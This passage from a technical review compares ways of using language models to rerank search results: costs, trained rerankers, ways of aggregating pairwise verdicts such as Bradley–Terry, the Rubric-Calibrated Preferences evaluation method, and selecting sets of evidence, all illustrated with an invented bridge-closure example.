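| Pointwise | 100 | 100 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Pairwise, full sort | about 660 | about 1,330 |
| Pairwise, full sort in both orders | about 1,330 | about 2,660 |
| Setwise, groups of three, top ten only | about 120 | about 370 |
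| Setwise, best and worst of the whole pool | 50 | 2,550 |
| Listwise, window of 20 moved by 10 | 9 per pass | 180 |

A method that makes fewer calls can still use more tokens. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, picking the top ten from the whole pool took ten calls and about 92,000 tokens per question. TourRank, which runs small tournaments between passages, took 26 calls but only 43,000 tokens, and it had a slightly better nDCG@10 (0.694 against 0.676).

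A method that uses more calls and tokens can still finish sooner. All 9,900 pairwise calls could run at once on enough hardware, but a sliding window has to finish one call before starting the next, as *JointRank* (2025) points out. Long replies are also slow, because a model writes one token at a time. When Li and colleagues' models wrote out an order for all 100 passages in a single call, they used about 9,300 tokens and took 22.5 seconds, while the ten whole-pool choices used ten times as many tokens and took 14 seconds.

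Wu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking*, show how far a determined team can cut the cost of pairwise judgement. They work at the bank Capital One, and they tested their changes on questions that users had put to its internal search system. Their first version took 61.36 seconds per question and the last took 0.37:

| Change | Seconds per question |
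|---|---|
| Starting point | 61.36 |
| Model about a seventh of the size | 22.50 |
| 5 candidates instead of 25 | 3.27 |
| Lower numerical precision | 2.23 |
| Each pair in one order only | 1.11 |
| Replies of exactly one token | 0.37 |

Of these changes, only cutting the number of candidates reduced quality, and the smaller model was slightly better. In one of the two datasets, the right document came first for 42% of questions before reranking, 59% after reranking 25 candidates and 52% after reranking five. The cut therefore lost about 40% of the gain from reranking in that dataset, though Wu and colleagues call the overall loss insignificant.

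### Rerankers in 2025 and 2026

Many recent rerankers show the model a list of passages but don't have it write out a ranking. *FIRST* (2024) introduced one way to do this. Each passage gets a single-token identifier, such as a letter. Before writing the first identifier of its ranking, the model computes a score for every letter, and FIRST sorts the passages by those scores. For the Ashford pool, the scores might put A first, then E, D, B and C. No passage can go missing or appear twice, and the model produces one token instead of a whole list.

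Ordinary listwise training teaches a model which identifier comes first, but not how to score the runners-up. FIRST therefore adds a training objective that rewards the correct order of all the scores. *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* (Chen, Pradeep and Lin, 2024) repeated the work with more models and found that ranking by first-token scores didn't harm quality on subjects outside the training data. It also found that ordinary training alone improved these scores somewhat.

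Other rerankers reason before they rank. *GroupRank* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits 100 passages into five groups of 20. For each group, the model writes out its reasoning and then scores every passage. The groups are independent, so all five calls can run at once, and a program then sorts the 100 scores. This brings back the calibration problem in a milder form, since a score has to mean the same thing in every group. Long and colleagues address this in training by rewarding the model for matching a reference distribution of scores as well as for ordering the passages correctly.

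On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions require more than matching words or topics, the 32-billion-parameter GroupRank scored an nDCG@10 of 0.380. ERank, a pointwise reranker of the same size that also reasons, scored 0.362. But ERank beat ReasonRank, a listwise reranker of the same size. Comparisons between prompts for models that haven't been trained to rerank may therefore poorly predict which trained reranker is best.

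*RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) combines written reasoning with scores taken from a model's attention weights rather than its written output. One model reads the question and 50 passages and writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning about them. A second model then reads the question, the passages and the reasoning. Its attention weights show how strongly each token draws on each earlier part of the text. RE³RANK adds up the weights from the reasoning to each passage and ranks the passages by the totals. It uses only two of the second model's hundreds of attention heads, the separate units that compute these weights.

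The 4-billion-parameter version of RE³RANK averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.822 over nine benchmarks. ReasonRank, which has 32 billion parameters and writes out its order, averaged 0.783. Yan and colleagues take the difference as evidence that writing out an order distorts the model's judgement. That may be right, but the two models were also trained differently, and two of the nine benchmarks come from collections that supplied RE³RANK's training questions. In a more controlled test, with the same base model and training method, using the reasoning instead of the question as the starting point for attention raised nDCG@10 from 0.803 to 0.822. RE³RANK was slower than QRRanker, an earlier reranker that uses attention from the question alone, taking 0.81 seconds per question compared with 0.28.

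### The MeVer study

*RankSteer* (2026) compares all four forms on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over eight benchmarks, listwise prompts had an nDCG@10 of 0.483, pairwise 0.470 and setwise 0.461. Pointwise judgement reached 0.460, but only after RankSteer had adjusted the model's internal activity to calibrate its scores. The gaps are small, and the order varies between benchmarks.

Bakagianni and Papadopoulos (2026) found a different result when they studied the final choice between a few strong candidates. *MEVER AT CHECKTHAT! 2026* describes their entry in a fact-checking competition. Each system was given a social media post in English, German or French that mentioned a study without naming it, and had to find the paper among 10,000. Only one paper counted as correct for each post.

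The MeVer system works in three steps:

1. A retriever, trained for this task, finds 20 candidate papers.
2. A reranker, also trained for the task, reads the post with each candidate and reorders them.
3. If the retriever and the reranker put different papers first, a judge model chooses from a handful of candidates. If they agree, the system keeps their choice and never calls the judge.

The rule in the third step saves many calls. The two models agreed on 60.6% of the posts in the development set, which the team used to tune the system, and 84.5% of those shared choices were correct. But the other 15.5%, which were wrong and amount to about 9% of all posts, are never sent to the judge.

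To choose a prompt, Bakagianni and Papadopoulos tested three forms on German posts, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. They used only posts where the retriever and reranker disagreed and the right paper was among the candidates in the prompt.

| Form | Instruction to the judge | Right paper chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker alone | None | 40.7% |
| Direct choice | Choose the one paper with the strongest evidence | 52.3% |
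| Listwise | Rank all the candidates, in RankGPT's wording | 48.8% |
| Pairwise | Keep the reranker's first choice unless another paper is clearly better | 44.2% |

Direct choice is a setwise judgement made in a single call. It probably did well here because the task was to find one paper, and the order of the others didn't matter. In a separate test, the judge was right 73.3% of the time whether or not it gave reasons.

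This is weaker evidence against pairwise judgement than it looks, because the "pairwise" prompt showed all the candidates at once rather than in separate comparisons. It presented the reranker's choice as the current best guess, with an instruction to keep it unless another paper was clearly better. A cautious judge would often keep it, and the reranker was wrong in 59.3% of these cases. The prompt that Qin and colleagues used has no such default.

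The test also covers one language and one model, which was already old in 2026. The paper doesn't report the number of posts, but it was probably small. All four percentages fit 86 posts, with 45, 42, 38 and 35 correct answers. If there were 86, direct choice got three more posts right than listwise ranking.

The final system used GPT-5.5 as the judge. The competition scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to fifth place, and 0 below that.

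| Language | Reranker alone | With GPT-5.5 | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.671 | 0.717 | 0.683 |
| German | 0.598 | 0.660 | 0.662 |
| French | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.707 |

The first two columns are for the development set. The system came 6th of 37 in the official test, but there is no test score for it without the judge. A stronger judge seems to have mattered at least as much as the prompt. On the German development posts, the system scored 0.618 with Llama 3 70B, 0.629 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.653 with GPT-5.5. But Bakagianni and Papadopoulos didn't repeat the comparison of prompts with GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear that direct choice would still have scored best.

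### How many candidates are worth comparing

A larger pool is more likely to include the right passage, but also gives the reranker more chances to promote a wrong one. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, measured this trade-off on 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. They reranked the first k results for each question, with k up to 1,000, and looked for the smallest k that gave the best top ten, which they call the question's optimal depth.

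As the pool of passages grew, the results kept improving for some questions, soon levelled off for others, and got worse for the rest. For example, a deeper pool didn't reliably help with the question of where the Clackamas County Fair takes place. Using the best depth for each question, which can only be known in hindsight, reduced the average pool to a fifth of the full 1,000 passages and improved the results by more than 7%.

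The best number of passages to rerank depended heavily on the quality of the first search. It averaged only about 20 after SPLADE, a trained search model, but reranking many more was useful after BM25, which matches words. Huo and colleagues tried to predict this number by having a language model grade the first ten results. With their method, reranking an average of 331 passages matched the quality of reranking all 1,000. With the best of 11 standard predictors, it took 511.

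These figures come from small trained rerankers, including monoT5, rather than prompted language models. GPT-4o-mini supplied the relevance labels, so the figures also depend on its judgement. Still, 20 passages is a sensible starting point after a strong first search, and about the most that Li and colleagues' models could handle in one setwise prompt without losing quality. After plain word matching, 100 or more is safer. Anyone with a few dozen labelled questions can check by increasing the pool until the results stop improving.

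### Which form suits which job

| Job | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that answer no part of the question | Pointwise | Gives each passage its own score, and all the calls can run at once |
| Pick the single best of about five strong candidates | Setwise | Takes one call, and the order of the losers doesn't matter |
| Settle a close call between two passages | Pairwise, in both orders | A change of verdict shows that the model has no stable preference |
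| Rank a pool with a small model that can't write valid lists | Pairwise, with a sort | The task is simple, and a sort avoids most of the 9,900 calls |
| Find the top ten of 100 with a strong model | Listwise in windows of 20, or setwise in groups of up to 20 | Needs few calls, but a program must check listwise replies for missing passages |
| Rerank for a user who is waiting | A trained reranker that reads scores instead of writing a list | Can take well under a second |
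| Choose A and E together for the Ashford question | None of the four alone | They order single passages, and this job needs a judgement of the whole set |

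## Turning comparisons into a ranking

Pairwise and setwise prompts produce verdicts such as "A beats D", which a program has to combine into a ranking. Different ways of combining them can produce different rankings from the same verdicts.

Suppose a judge model compares every pair in the Ashford pool ten times, five times in each order. Each cell shows how often the passage in that row beat the passage in that column:

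| | A | B | C | D | E | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 32 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 6 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| **C** | 1 | 4 | – | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| **D** | 2 | 8 | 7 | – | 4 | 21 |
| **E** | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 | – | 23 |

Most of these results are sensible. The exception is that C, the long article on metal fatigue, beat E six times out of ten, although E has the reopening date and C never mentions the bridge.

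### Copeland, Borda and Kemeny

Copeland's method gives a passage one point for each opponent that it beats more often than not. A beats all four others and gets 4 points, D and E get 2 each, and B and C get 1 each. The ranking is A, then D and E tied, then B and C tied. Qin and colleagues use a version of this in Pairwise Ranking Prompting, where each passage in a tied comparison gets half a point. Passages with the same total keep their order from the first search.

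Another version subtracts each passage's losses from its wins. If the verdicts were all consistent, the five scores would be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Here they are 4, 0, 0, −2 and −2, so some verdicts contradict one another. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025) uses the distance from the consistent pattern to estimate how often a model errs when it compares academic texts.

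Copeland's method ignores the margin of victory, so A's 6–4 win over E counts as much as its 9–1 win over C. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) proposes treating wins below a threshold margin as draws, with half a point for each side. If 6–4 is a draw, A has 3.5 points, D and E have 2.5 each, C has 1 and B has 0.5. That puts C above B, but only because C now also gets half a point from its draw with E.

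The Borda count gives a passage one point for each passage ranked below it, then adds up its points from all the rankings. In a ranking of five, the first passage gets 4 points and the last gets 0. With pairwise verdicts, a passage's Borda score is therefore its total number of wins, shown in the last column of the table. (*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calls this total a Copeland count and treats it as the special case of Borda in which every ranking has two items.) The order is A, E, D, C, B. Borda uses the margins, so it can separate D from E. But it also counts all six of C's wins over E, which lift C above B even though B won their direct comparison.

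Kemeny's method chooses the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Here that order is A, E, D, B, C, which contradicts 28 of the 100 verdicts, including the six in which C beat E. Every other order contradicts more, and the Borda order contradicts 30. Of the three methods, only Kemeny's puts B above C here.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Five passages have 120 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, so longer lists require shortcuts. The benefit over simpler methods may also be small. *Found in the Middle* (2023) uses Kemeny's method to merge several model rankings of the same list, and compares it with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each item by adding up 1/(k + rank) across the rankings. Kemeny's method did better in eight of ten comparisons, but only by 0.23 points on average, and reciprocal rank fusion achieved 93.5% of the improvement.

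### Sorting with the model as comparator

Comparing every pair is practical for five passages but rarely for 100. A sort needs far fewer comparisons because it assumes the verdicts are transitive. If A beats E and E beats B, the program places A above B without having the model compare them.

Quicksort, for example, picks one passage as the pivot and compares every other passage with it. Winners go above the pivot and losers below, and the same procedure then sorts each group. Suppose the judge model compares each pair once and always gives the majority verdict from the table. With E as the pivot, A and C go above E, while B and D go below. The model then prefers A to C and D to B, so the ranking is A, C, E, D, B.

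This takes six comparisons instead of ten, but the model's mistake in choosing C over E puts C second. The model would choose both B and D over C, but the program never makes those comparisons. If the pivot is D, the program never compares C with E, so the mistake has no effect and the ranking is A, E, D, B, C. If the pivot is C, the same mistake puts E last.

Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, assume that each verdict is wrong independently with the same small probability. Under this assumption, quicksort with random pivots on a long list puts, on average, about twice as many pairs in the wrong order as asking about every pair and keeping each answer as it is.

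The factor of two arises because quicksort is less likely to compare passages that are far apart, but a wrong verdict on them misorders more pairs. Quicksort directly compares two passages that are *d* places apart in the correct order with probability 2/(*d* + 1). If that verdict is wrong and all others are right, *d* pairs end up in the wrong order. The expected number of misordered pairs is therefore 2*d*/(*d* + 1), which is 1 for neighbours and approaches 2 for passages far apart. In the Kemeny order, E and C are three places apart, so quicksort has a 50% chance of using their wrong verdict, which would misorder three pairs.

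This is fairly reassuring, since a model is more likely to make mistakes about passages of similar quality, which are usually close together in the ranking. But a user gets a single ranking rather than the average of many, and a useful passage can fall a long way in it.

Quicksort also suits language models because comparisons with the same pivot don't depend on one another, so a program can send them together. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) measures an algorithm's efficiency by model calls instead of comparisons, and finds quicksort a natural choice when a program can batch its comparisons.

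*BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) relies more heavily on transitivity. Its program records every preference it can extract from the model's ordering of a small group, infers what follows from them, and stops once it has determined the top places. Across 14 benchmarks and five models, it nearly matched the quality of pairwise reranking with about a seventh of the tokens. When preferences form a cycle, it treats the passages involved as tied. That is reasonable if the model can't separate them, but it can also discard real differences. In the Ashford table, E beats D, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats E, so all four would tie for second place.

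### When the calls run out

A sort may also be useless until it finishes. Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, had the small model Flan-T5-XL rerank 100 passages for each TREC question from 2019 and 2020, with a fixed limit on calls. Each comparison took two calls, one per order. They compared three sorts with an older algorithm that runs small tournaments and concentrates on passages likely to reach the top ten. The results are nDCG@10, and BM25 alone scored about 0.49:

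| Calls per question | Heapsort | Quicksort | Bubble sort | Tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.301 |
| 300 | 0.230 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.661 |
| 500 | 0.682 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.670 |

Heapsort had the best result with 500 calls, but with 300 it was much worse than not reranking. The tournaments were best between about 200 and 450 calls.

However, the tournaments lost that advantage when every method had enough calls to finish. Over seven datasets, they averaged 0.558 with 399 calls, while bubble sort for the top ten averaged 0.604 with 941.

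### Repeated comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Repeating a comparison makes the result more reliable if the errors are random. A model that picks the better passage 70% of the time gets it right about 78% of the time by majority vote over three tries, and 90% over nine.

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove a bias. If the language model prefers C to E because C is long, comparing them another hundred times will only confirm that preference. But comparisons with other passages can help, and the Bradley–Terry model is a systematic way to use them.

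The model gives each passage a hidden strength, *s*, and derives the chance of a win from the gap between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two passages of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger passage a 73% chance. The formula can also be used to find the gap from comparison results. A beat D in 8 of 10 comparisons, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1. The exponential of the gap equals the odds, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

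That estimate uses only one pair. In practice, a program fits all the strengths together, choosing the values that make the observed wins most probable. For the Ashford table they are:

| Passage | A | E | D | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.17 | 0.26 | 0.08 | −0.56 | −0.95 |

The gap between A and D is now about 1.1 instead of 1.39, because their results against the other passages count too. The gap between E and C is 0.82, so E should beat C about 69% of the time. C won six of their ten direct comparisons, but the results against A, B and D outweigh that.

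The order is the same as Borda's, as it always is when the model has compared every pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry model is more useful when some pairs are missing. *Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers* (2022) tests several ways to build a ranking from a sample of pairs. One of them adds up preference probabilities and counts each missing comparison as zero, so a passage can lose points just because the program compared it less often. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the comparisons that took place, and a win over a strong passage counts for more than one over a weak passage.

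Elo ratings, which come from chess, are a popular alternative. They change after each comparison, so the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, as *Joint Consistency* (2026) points out. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't depend on that order, and it can also account for how strong each preference is. In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026), a plain Bradley–Terry fit had the best overall results of several methods. That test used model preferences between research papers, so the result may not carry over to passages.

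A passage that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength. The usual solution is to add a small penalty on large strengths.

### Why strengths have no zero point

The formula uses only the gap between two strengths, so adding 100 to every strength in the table would leave every predicted probability the same. Programs usually set the average to zero, so A's strength of 1.17 means only that A is 1.17 above the average of these five passages. Adding ten more articles like C to the pool would raise A's strength without making A any better.

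The best passage for another question could also have a strength of 1.17, even if nothing in that question's pool answers it. A rule such as "keep every passage above 1" therefore means different things for different questions. This is a limitation for a search system, which has to determine whether its best passage is good enough or whether to search again.

A gap of 1 between scores can also mean a large difference in quality for one question and a small one for another, because a judge model's preferences may be strong in one pool of passages and weak in another.

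### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

In September 2026, Schmidt and colleagues published Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, a method designed to solve this problem. It uses comparisons to order the documents for each question and a fixed set of yes/no criteria to put all the questions on one scale.

The first step is a tournament. For each question, the judge model reads documents from a pool of 150 in windows of ten and scores each from −5 to 5. The prompt defines a one-point gap as 73% confidence that the higher-scored document is better, and a two-point gap as 88% confidence. The program keeps only the score differences, which give 45 pairwise preferences per window, and fits Bradley–Terry strengths to them.

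The full procedure uses 216 windows per question, so each document appears about 14 times. The first windows are random, and later ones group documents of similar estimated quality. Each of these windows is also shown to the model with its documents in reverse order. For the last 56 windows, the program chooses documents near the top that the model has rarely compared and that are nearly equally likely to rank in either order.

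The judge model also answers five yes/no questions about each document on its own:

| Criterion | What the document must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Have a topic clearly related to the question | −2.57 |
| Information utility | Contain specific information that helps to answer it | −2.00 |
| Entity or detail match | Discuss the particular thing in the question | −0.25 |
| Direct answer | Answer the main question explicitly | 0.71 |
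| Thorough treatment | Cover the topic in depth | 4.12 |

The difficulties come from the model's answers on the NanoBEIR benchmarks. A high number means that few documents pass.

Item response theory, a method for scoring exams, connects the two parts. In an exam, each student has an ability and each item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Students who sat different papers can be compared if the papers share some items. Here the documents are the students, and the five criteria are the shared items:

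calibrated score = spread × Bradley–Terry strength + offset

P(document passes a criterion) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (calibrated score − difficulty)))

The number *k* measures how sharply a criterion separates good documents from bad ones. The difficulties and the values of *k* are the same for all questions, but each question has its own spread and offset. The program finds the values that best fit the yes/no answers.

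In the Ashford pool, an invented spread of 1.5 and offset of −0.5 turn A's strength of 1.17 into a calibrated score of about 1.26. For "direct answer", *k* is 1.16, so A has a 65% chance of passing. If a question's pool contains no answer, its best document may also have a strength of 1.17, but the documents fail nearly every criterion, so the fit might give the pool an offset of −4. With the same spread, the best document's calibrated score is about −2.2, and its chance of passing is 3%.

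Calibration can't change the order within a question, because it multiplies every document's strength by the same positive spread and adds the same offset. It therefore can't correct a mistake in the tournament, and C would still rank above B.

On NanoBEIR, the spread ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 for the middle 90% of questions, so the same gap in strength could mean about three times as much for one question as for another.

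Finally, the program averages a document's chances of passing the five criteria, giving more weight to criteria that separate documents more sharply. This average, called the gain, is between 0 and 1. Schmidt and colleagues use gains in place of human labels to calculate nDCG, and call the measure RCP-nDCG. On NanoBEIR, 63.5% of the pairs of rerankers had statistically significant differences in RCP-nDCG, compared with 34.1% in ordinary nDCG.

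### The test against human grades

The extra differences a measure finds may not be real. To check, Schmidt and colleagues paid 46 outside annotators, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. The annotators saw a question and a shuffled mixture of the top five documents from two rerankers, without knowing which reranker chose which document. They graded each document from 0 to 4, giving 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents.

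Calibration made scores much more comparable across questions. The correlation between a question's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with uncalibrated strengths to 0.795 with calibrated scores.

The gains also identified useful documents better than the benchmarks' own labels did. If the annotators judged one document useful and another not, the gain ranks the useful one higher with probability 0.910 (the AUC, for which chance is 0.5). For the benchmark labels, the AUC was 0.651. Part of the difference arises because the labels are mostly yes or no and gave about half of these pairs the same value. But the annotators also judged that 37.5% of the documents labelled relevant weren't useful.

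On NanoBEIR, calibration raised the AUC from 0.829 to 0.939. A simpler correction, which gave every question the same average and spread without using the criteria, lowered it from 0.829 to 0.756. This makes sense because the simpler correction treats a pool of poor documents as if it were as good as any other.

The gains can also help set a threshold for "good enough". They roughly matched the chance that an annotator would find a document useful, with an average error of 5.4 percentage points. At a gain of 0.3, for example, about three in ten grades should be "useful" or better.

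The annotators' grades also showed which of two rerankers had the better top five. In 185 contests, exactly one of the two measures, RCP-nDCG or ordinary nDCG, matched the annotators' choice. RCP-nDCG was the one that matched in 134 of them (72.4%). Chance is about 53%, because ordinary nDCG produces more ties and a tie can't match the annotators' choice.

This is good evidence for the tournament but not much evidence about calibration, because using uncalibrated strengths would have changed the winner in only 7 of the 289 contests in which the annotators had a preference. Calibration is mainly useful for comparing documents across questions.

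Small differences in RCP-nDCG mean very little. When two lists differed by less than 0.02, the annotators agreed with RCP-nDCG in 47.2% of contests, which is no better than chance. When the difference was at least 0.20, they agreed in 96.8%. They agreed with ordinary nDCG in only 53.1% of contests, even when the difference was at least 0.20. The study deliberately included many contests in which the two measures disagreed, so the 53.1% figure would probably be higher in a random sample.

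### Rerankers trained on model preferences

Three of the 14 rerankers in the study, ZeroEntropy's zerank models, were trained on pairwise preferences from several language models. A measure based on a language model might favour them because they learned similar preferences. On NanoBEIR they took the last three places under ordinary nDCG, but first, second and fourth under RCP-nDCG.

Schmidt and colleagues tested this suspicion with the human grades. In 66 contests, RCP-nDCG scored a zerank reranker above its opponent and ordinary nDCG scored it below. The annotators chose the zerank reranker in 78.8% of them. The two measures also disagreed in 94 contests without a zerank reranker, and the annotators sided with RCP-nDCG in 68.1% of those, so its success doesn't depend on the three zerank models.

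The evidence from the TREC labels is less clear. RCP-nDCG ranked zerank-2 first of 18 systems for both 2019 and 2020, while ordinary nDCG, using labels from NIST's assessors, ranked it 14th and 9th. Its gap from the leader under ordinary nDCG wasn't statistically significant in either year. The assessors also never saw some of the passages zerank-2 chose, and ordinary nDCG counts those as irrelevant. Excluding unlabelled passages raised it to 9th and 5th, so they explain only part of the disagreement.

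RCP-nDCG favoured the same reranker as the NIST labels in all 14 pairs that those labels clearly separated in 2019 and all 37 in 2020. With both years combined, it agreed on 36 of 39 pairs, and the only significant reversal involved zerank-2. The models may still share some preferences, a concern that is part of a wider dispute over labels made by models.

### Costs and limits

The method is designed for building benchmarks, not for live search. It needs 316 calls per question, 216 for the tournament windows and 100 for the criteria. A run on the TREC questions, with a smaller model and fewer appearances per document, cost $3.72 per question at public prices. Using half the judgements cut this to $1.87 and barely changed the ranking of the systems. Adding a document from outside the pool requires new judgements and a new fit.

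For live search, it would take less computation to rank the passages by comparison first, then ask the yes/no questions only about the top few. The yes/no criteria alone separated 60.7% of the pairs of rerankers on NanoBEIR, nearly as many as the full method, but they left many documents for the same query tied.

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that Cohere, which funded the work, sells two of the rerankers in the test. The new measure didn't obviously help either of them on NanoBEIR, where one fell from 4th to 5th and the other from 8th to 11th. The human test isn't entirely independent of the method, because the questions put to annotators deliberately resemble four of the five criteria.

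The judge model and the annotators assessed how relevant a document seemed without checking whether it was true. If D misreported the inspection and gave the wrong cause, it could still pass "direct answer" and get a high gain.

The method also scores each document alone, so it ignores repetition between documents. This was a problem on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need two facts from two documents. A second document about the first fact could outrank the only document with the other fact. Schmidt and colleagues had three other language models compare the top-scoring documents with the benchmark's pair. In all eight cases that produced a decision, the models chose the benchmark's pair. In the Ashford pool, D could outrank E in the same way.

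## Comparing whole sets of evidence

For the Ashford question, A and D are a worse pair than A and E because they leave out the reopening date. A judge model that scores passages one at a time can still rank them higher. If it gives A 9 out of 10, D 8 and E 7, A and D have the highest total, with 17 points to 16 for A and E. The value of D depends on whether A is already in the set, and a score for D alone doesn't account for that.

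Five properties help to explain why one set is better than another:

| Property | Meaning | Ashford example |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | The passages contribute different facts that the answer needs | A gives the cause and E the date |
| Redundancy | The passages repeat the same facts | A and D |
| Conflict | The passages contradict one another | D would conflict with A if it blamed a corroded bearing |
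| Completeness | The set contains every fact that the answer needs | A and E have both facts; A and D lack the date |
| Sufficiency | A reader with no other knowledge could work out the answer from the set | A and E, provided that E identifies the bridge |

A set of passages can be complete without being sufficient. If the bridge appeared in E as "the Mill Lane crossing" and no passage connected the two names, A and E would contain both facts, but a reader couldn't tell that the date belonged to the Ashford bridge.

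A sufficient set is minimal if removing any passage would make it insufficient. A and E form a minimal set, and so do D and E. A, D and E together are sufficient but not minimal. Single-passage criteria are still useful for choosing between the two minimal sets, and authority favours A and E.

A passage that conflicts with the others is sometimes worth keeping. If D misreported the inspection, it should be dropped, but if two inspections reached different conclusions, the reader needs to know about both.

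A judge model can't compare every possible set of passages, because even 20 candidate passages form more than a million sets. Most of the methods below build one good set or narrow the choice to a few sets.

### Listing what the question needs

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe a method called SetR. The judge model sees the question and 20 passages in one prompt, which has three steps:

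1. List the information needed to answer the question.
2. For each item on the list, find the passages that contain it.
3. Choose the passages that best cover clear and diverse information. There is no fixed number.

For the Ashford question, the list would have two items, the cause and the date. Passages A and D match the cause and E matches the date, so A and E are a good choice. Adding D wouldn't strictly violate the prompt.

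GPT-4o followed these steps for 40,000 web-search questions, and Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its reasoning and choices. They tested SetR on four benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages. In the cleanest comparison, GPT-4o did all the ranking and selecting itself, and the same small model wrote the answers each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

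| Task for GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, then pass on the top five | 33.9 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 45.7 |
| Select a set without reasoning | 38.3 | 35.8 | 11.5 | 46.2 |
| List the needs, then select a set | 39.2 | 35.7 | 12.3 | 46.4 |

Selecting a set beat ranking on all four benchmarks, but most of the gain came without the list of needs, which is supposed to be the main idea.

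The trained SetR model also passed on fewer passages, 2.9 on average, while the ranking method always passed on five. Irrelevant passages can distract an answering model, so some of the improvement may come from sending fewer of them. On HotpotQA, the answering model read about 430 tokens with SetR and 1,430 with a comparable reranker, but SetR itself wrote about 320 tokens, compared with 80 for the reranker.

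### Adding one passage at a time

Another approach is to build the set gradually and ask what each new passage would add. LANCER, a method from Ju, Landry and colleagues (2026), in *LANCER*, allows this to be done with simple arithmetic. A language model writes sub-questions, then rates from 0 to 5 how well each passage answers each one. For the Ashford pool the ratings might be:

| | Why did it close? | When did it reopen? | Sum |
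|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(E gets only a 3 here because the notice gives a planned date.) Ranking by the sums would select A and D. A greedy version of LANCER instead repeatedly adds the passage that most increases the value of the set:

value of a set = sum over sub-questions of the best rating of any passage in the set

A alone has a value of 5. Adding D leaves the value at 5, because A already answers the same sub-question better. Adding E raises it to 8, so the program chooses E.

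Ju and colleagues tested LANCER on requests for long reports, mostly using two sub-questions and the plain sum. On 19 requests, with one of the three initial search methods, LANCER's top ten passages covered 75.3% of the information the reports needed, compared with 68.4% for a listwise prompt using the same judge model. On another 50 requests, LANCER covered 68.5%, slightly less than pointwise judgement (70.2%).

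Coverage rose from 75.3% to 80.8% on the first set of requests and from 68.5% to 80.1% on the second when LANCER used the benchmark's own sub-questions instead of the model's. The benchmark's sub-questions came from lists of the facts each report should contain. LANCER had therefore missed a lot of useful evidence in the pool because the model's sub-questions were incomplete or poorly chosen. Having the model write more sub-questions gave little further benefit.

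Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, study minimal sufficient evidence for people who check claims. Their aim is to order sentences so that a reader can stop as early as possible. The score for an ordering is

1 / (sentences read before the evidence is sufficient − fewest that could be sufficient + 1)

If the Ashford passages appear in the order A, D, E, the reader has to read three passages when two would have been enough, so the score is 1/(3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. If A and E are the first two passages, the score is 1.

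On 1,000 claims, GPT-4o averaged 0.69 when it ordered all the sentences at once and 0.75 when it picked one sentence at a time, with its earlier picks in the prompt. The one-at-a-time method's score fell as claims needed more sentences, from 0.94 for one sentence to 0.73 for two and 0.51 for three or more.

Five computer science students then used these rankings to check 100 claims. They judged 94% of the claims correctly and read 2.48 sentences on average. With a fixed set of sentences chosen by a language model, they judged 74% correctly and read 3.85 on average. Most of the gap came from claims they couldn't decide, which made up 23% of claims with the fixed sets and 5% with the rankings. The study was small, and only readers of a ranking could continue to another sentence if they needed it. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the remaining passages available after choosing a set.

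### Measuring the effect on the answering model

A set can look complete to a judge model and still not help the model that writes the answer. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSet*, measure that effect directly and use it to train a selector. Their procedure for producing candidate sets has three steps:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. It selects passages for the original question and for each sub-question, using SetR's method.
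3. It selects again from this smaller pool, with only the original question in view, to remove repetition.

They ran the procedure ten times per training question to get different sets. For each set S, they measured how unlikely the answering model found the correct answer:

H(S) = −(1/N) × sum of log p(each token of the correct answer, given the question, S and the earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the answer. A lower H means that the model finds the correct answer more likely. They then subtracted the value without any passages, because the model may already know the answer:

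ΔH = H(S) − H(no passages)

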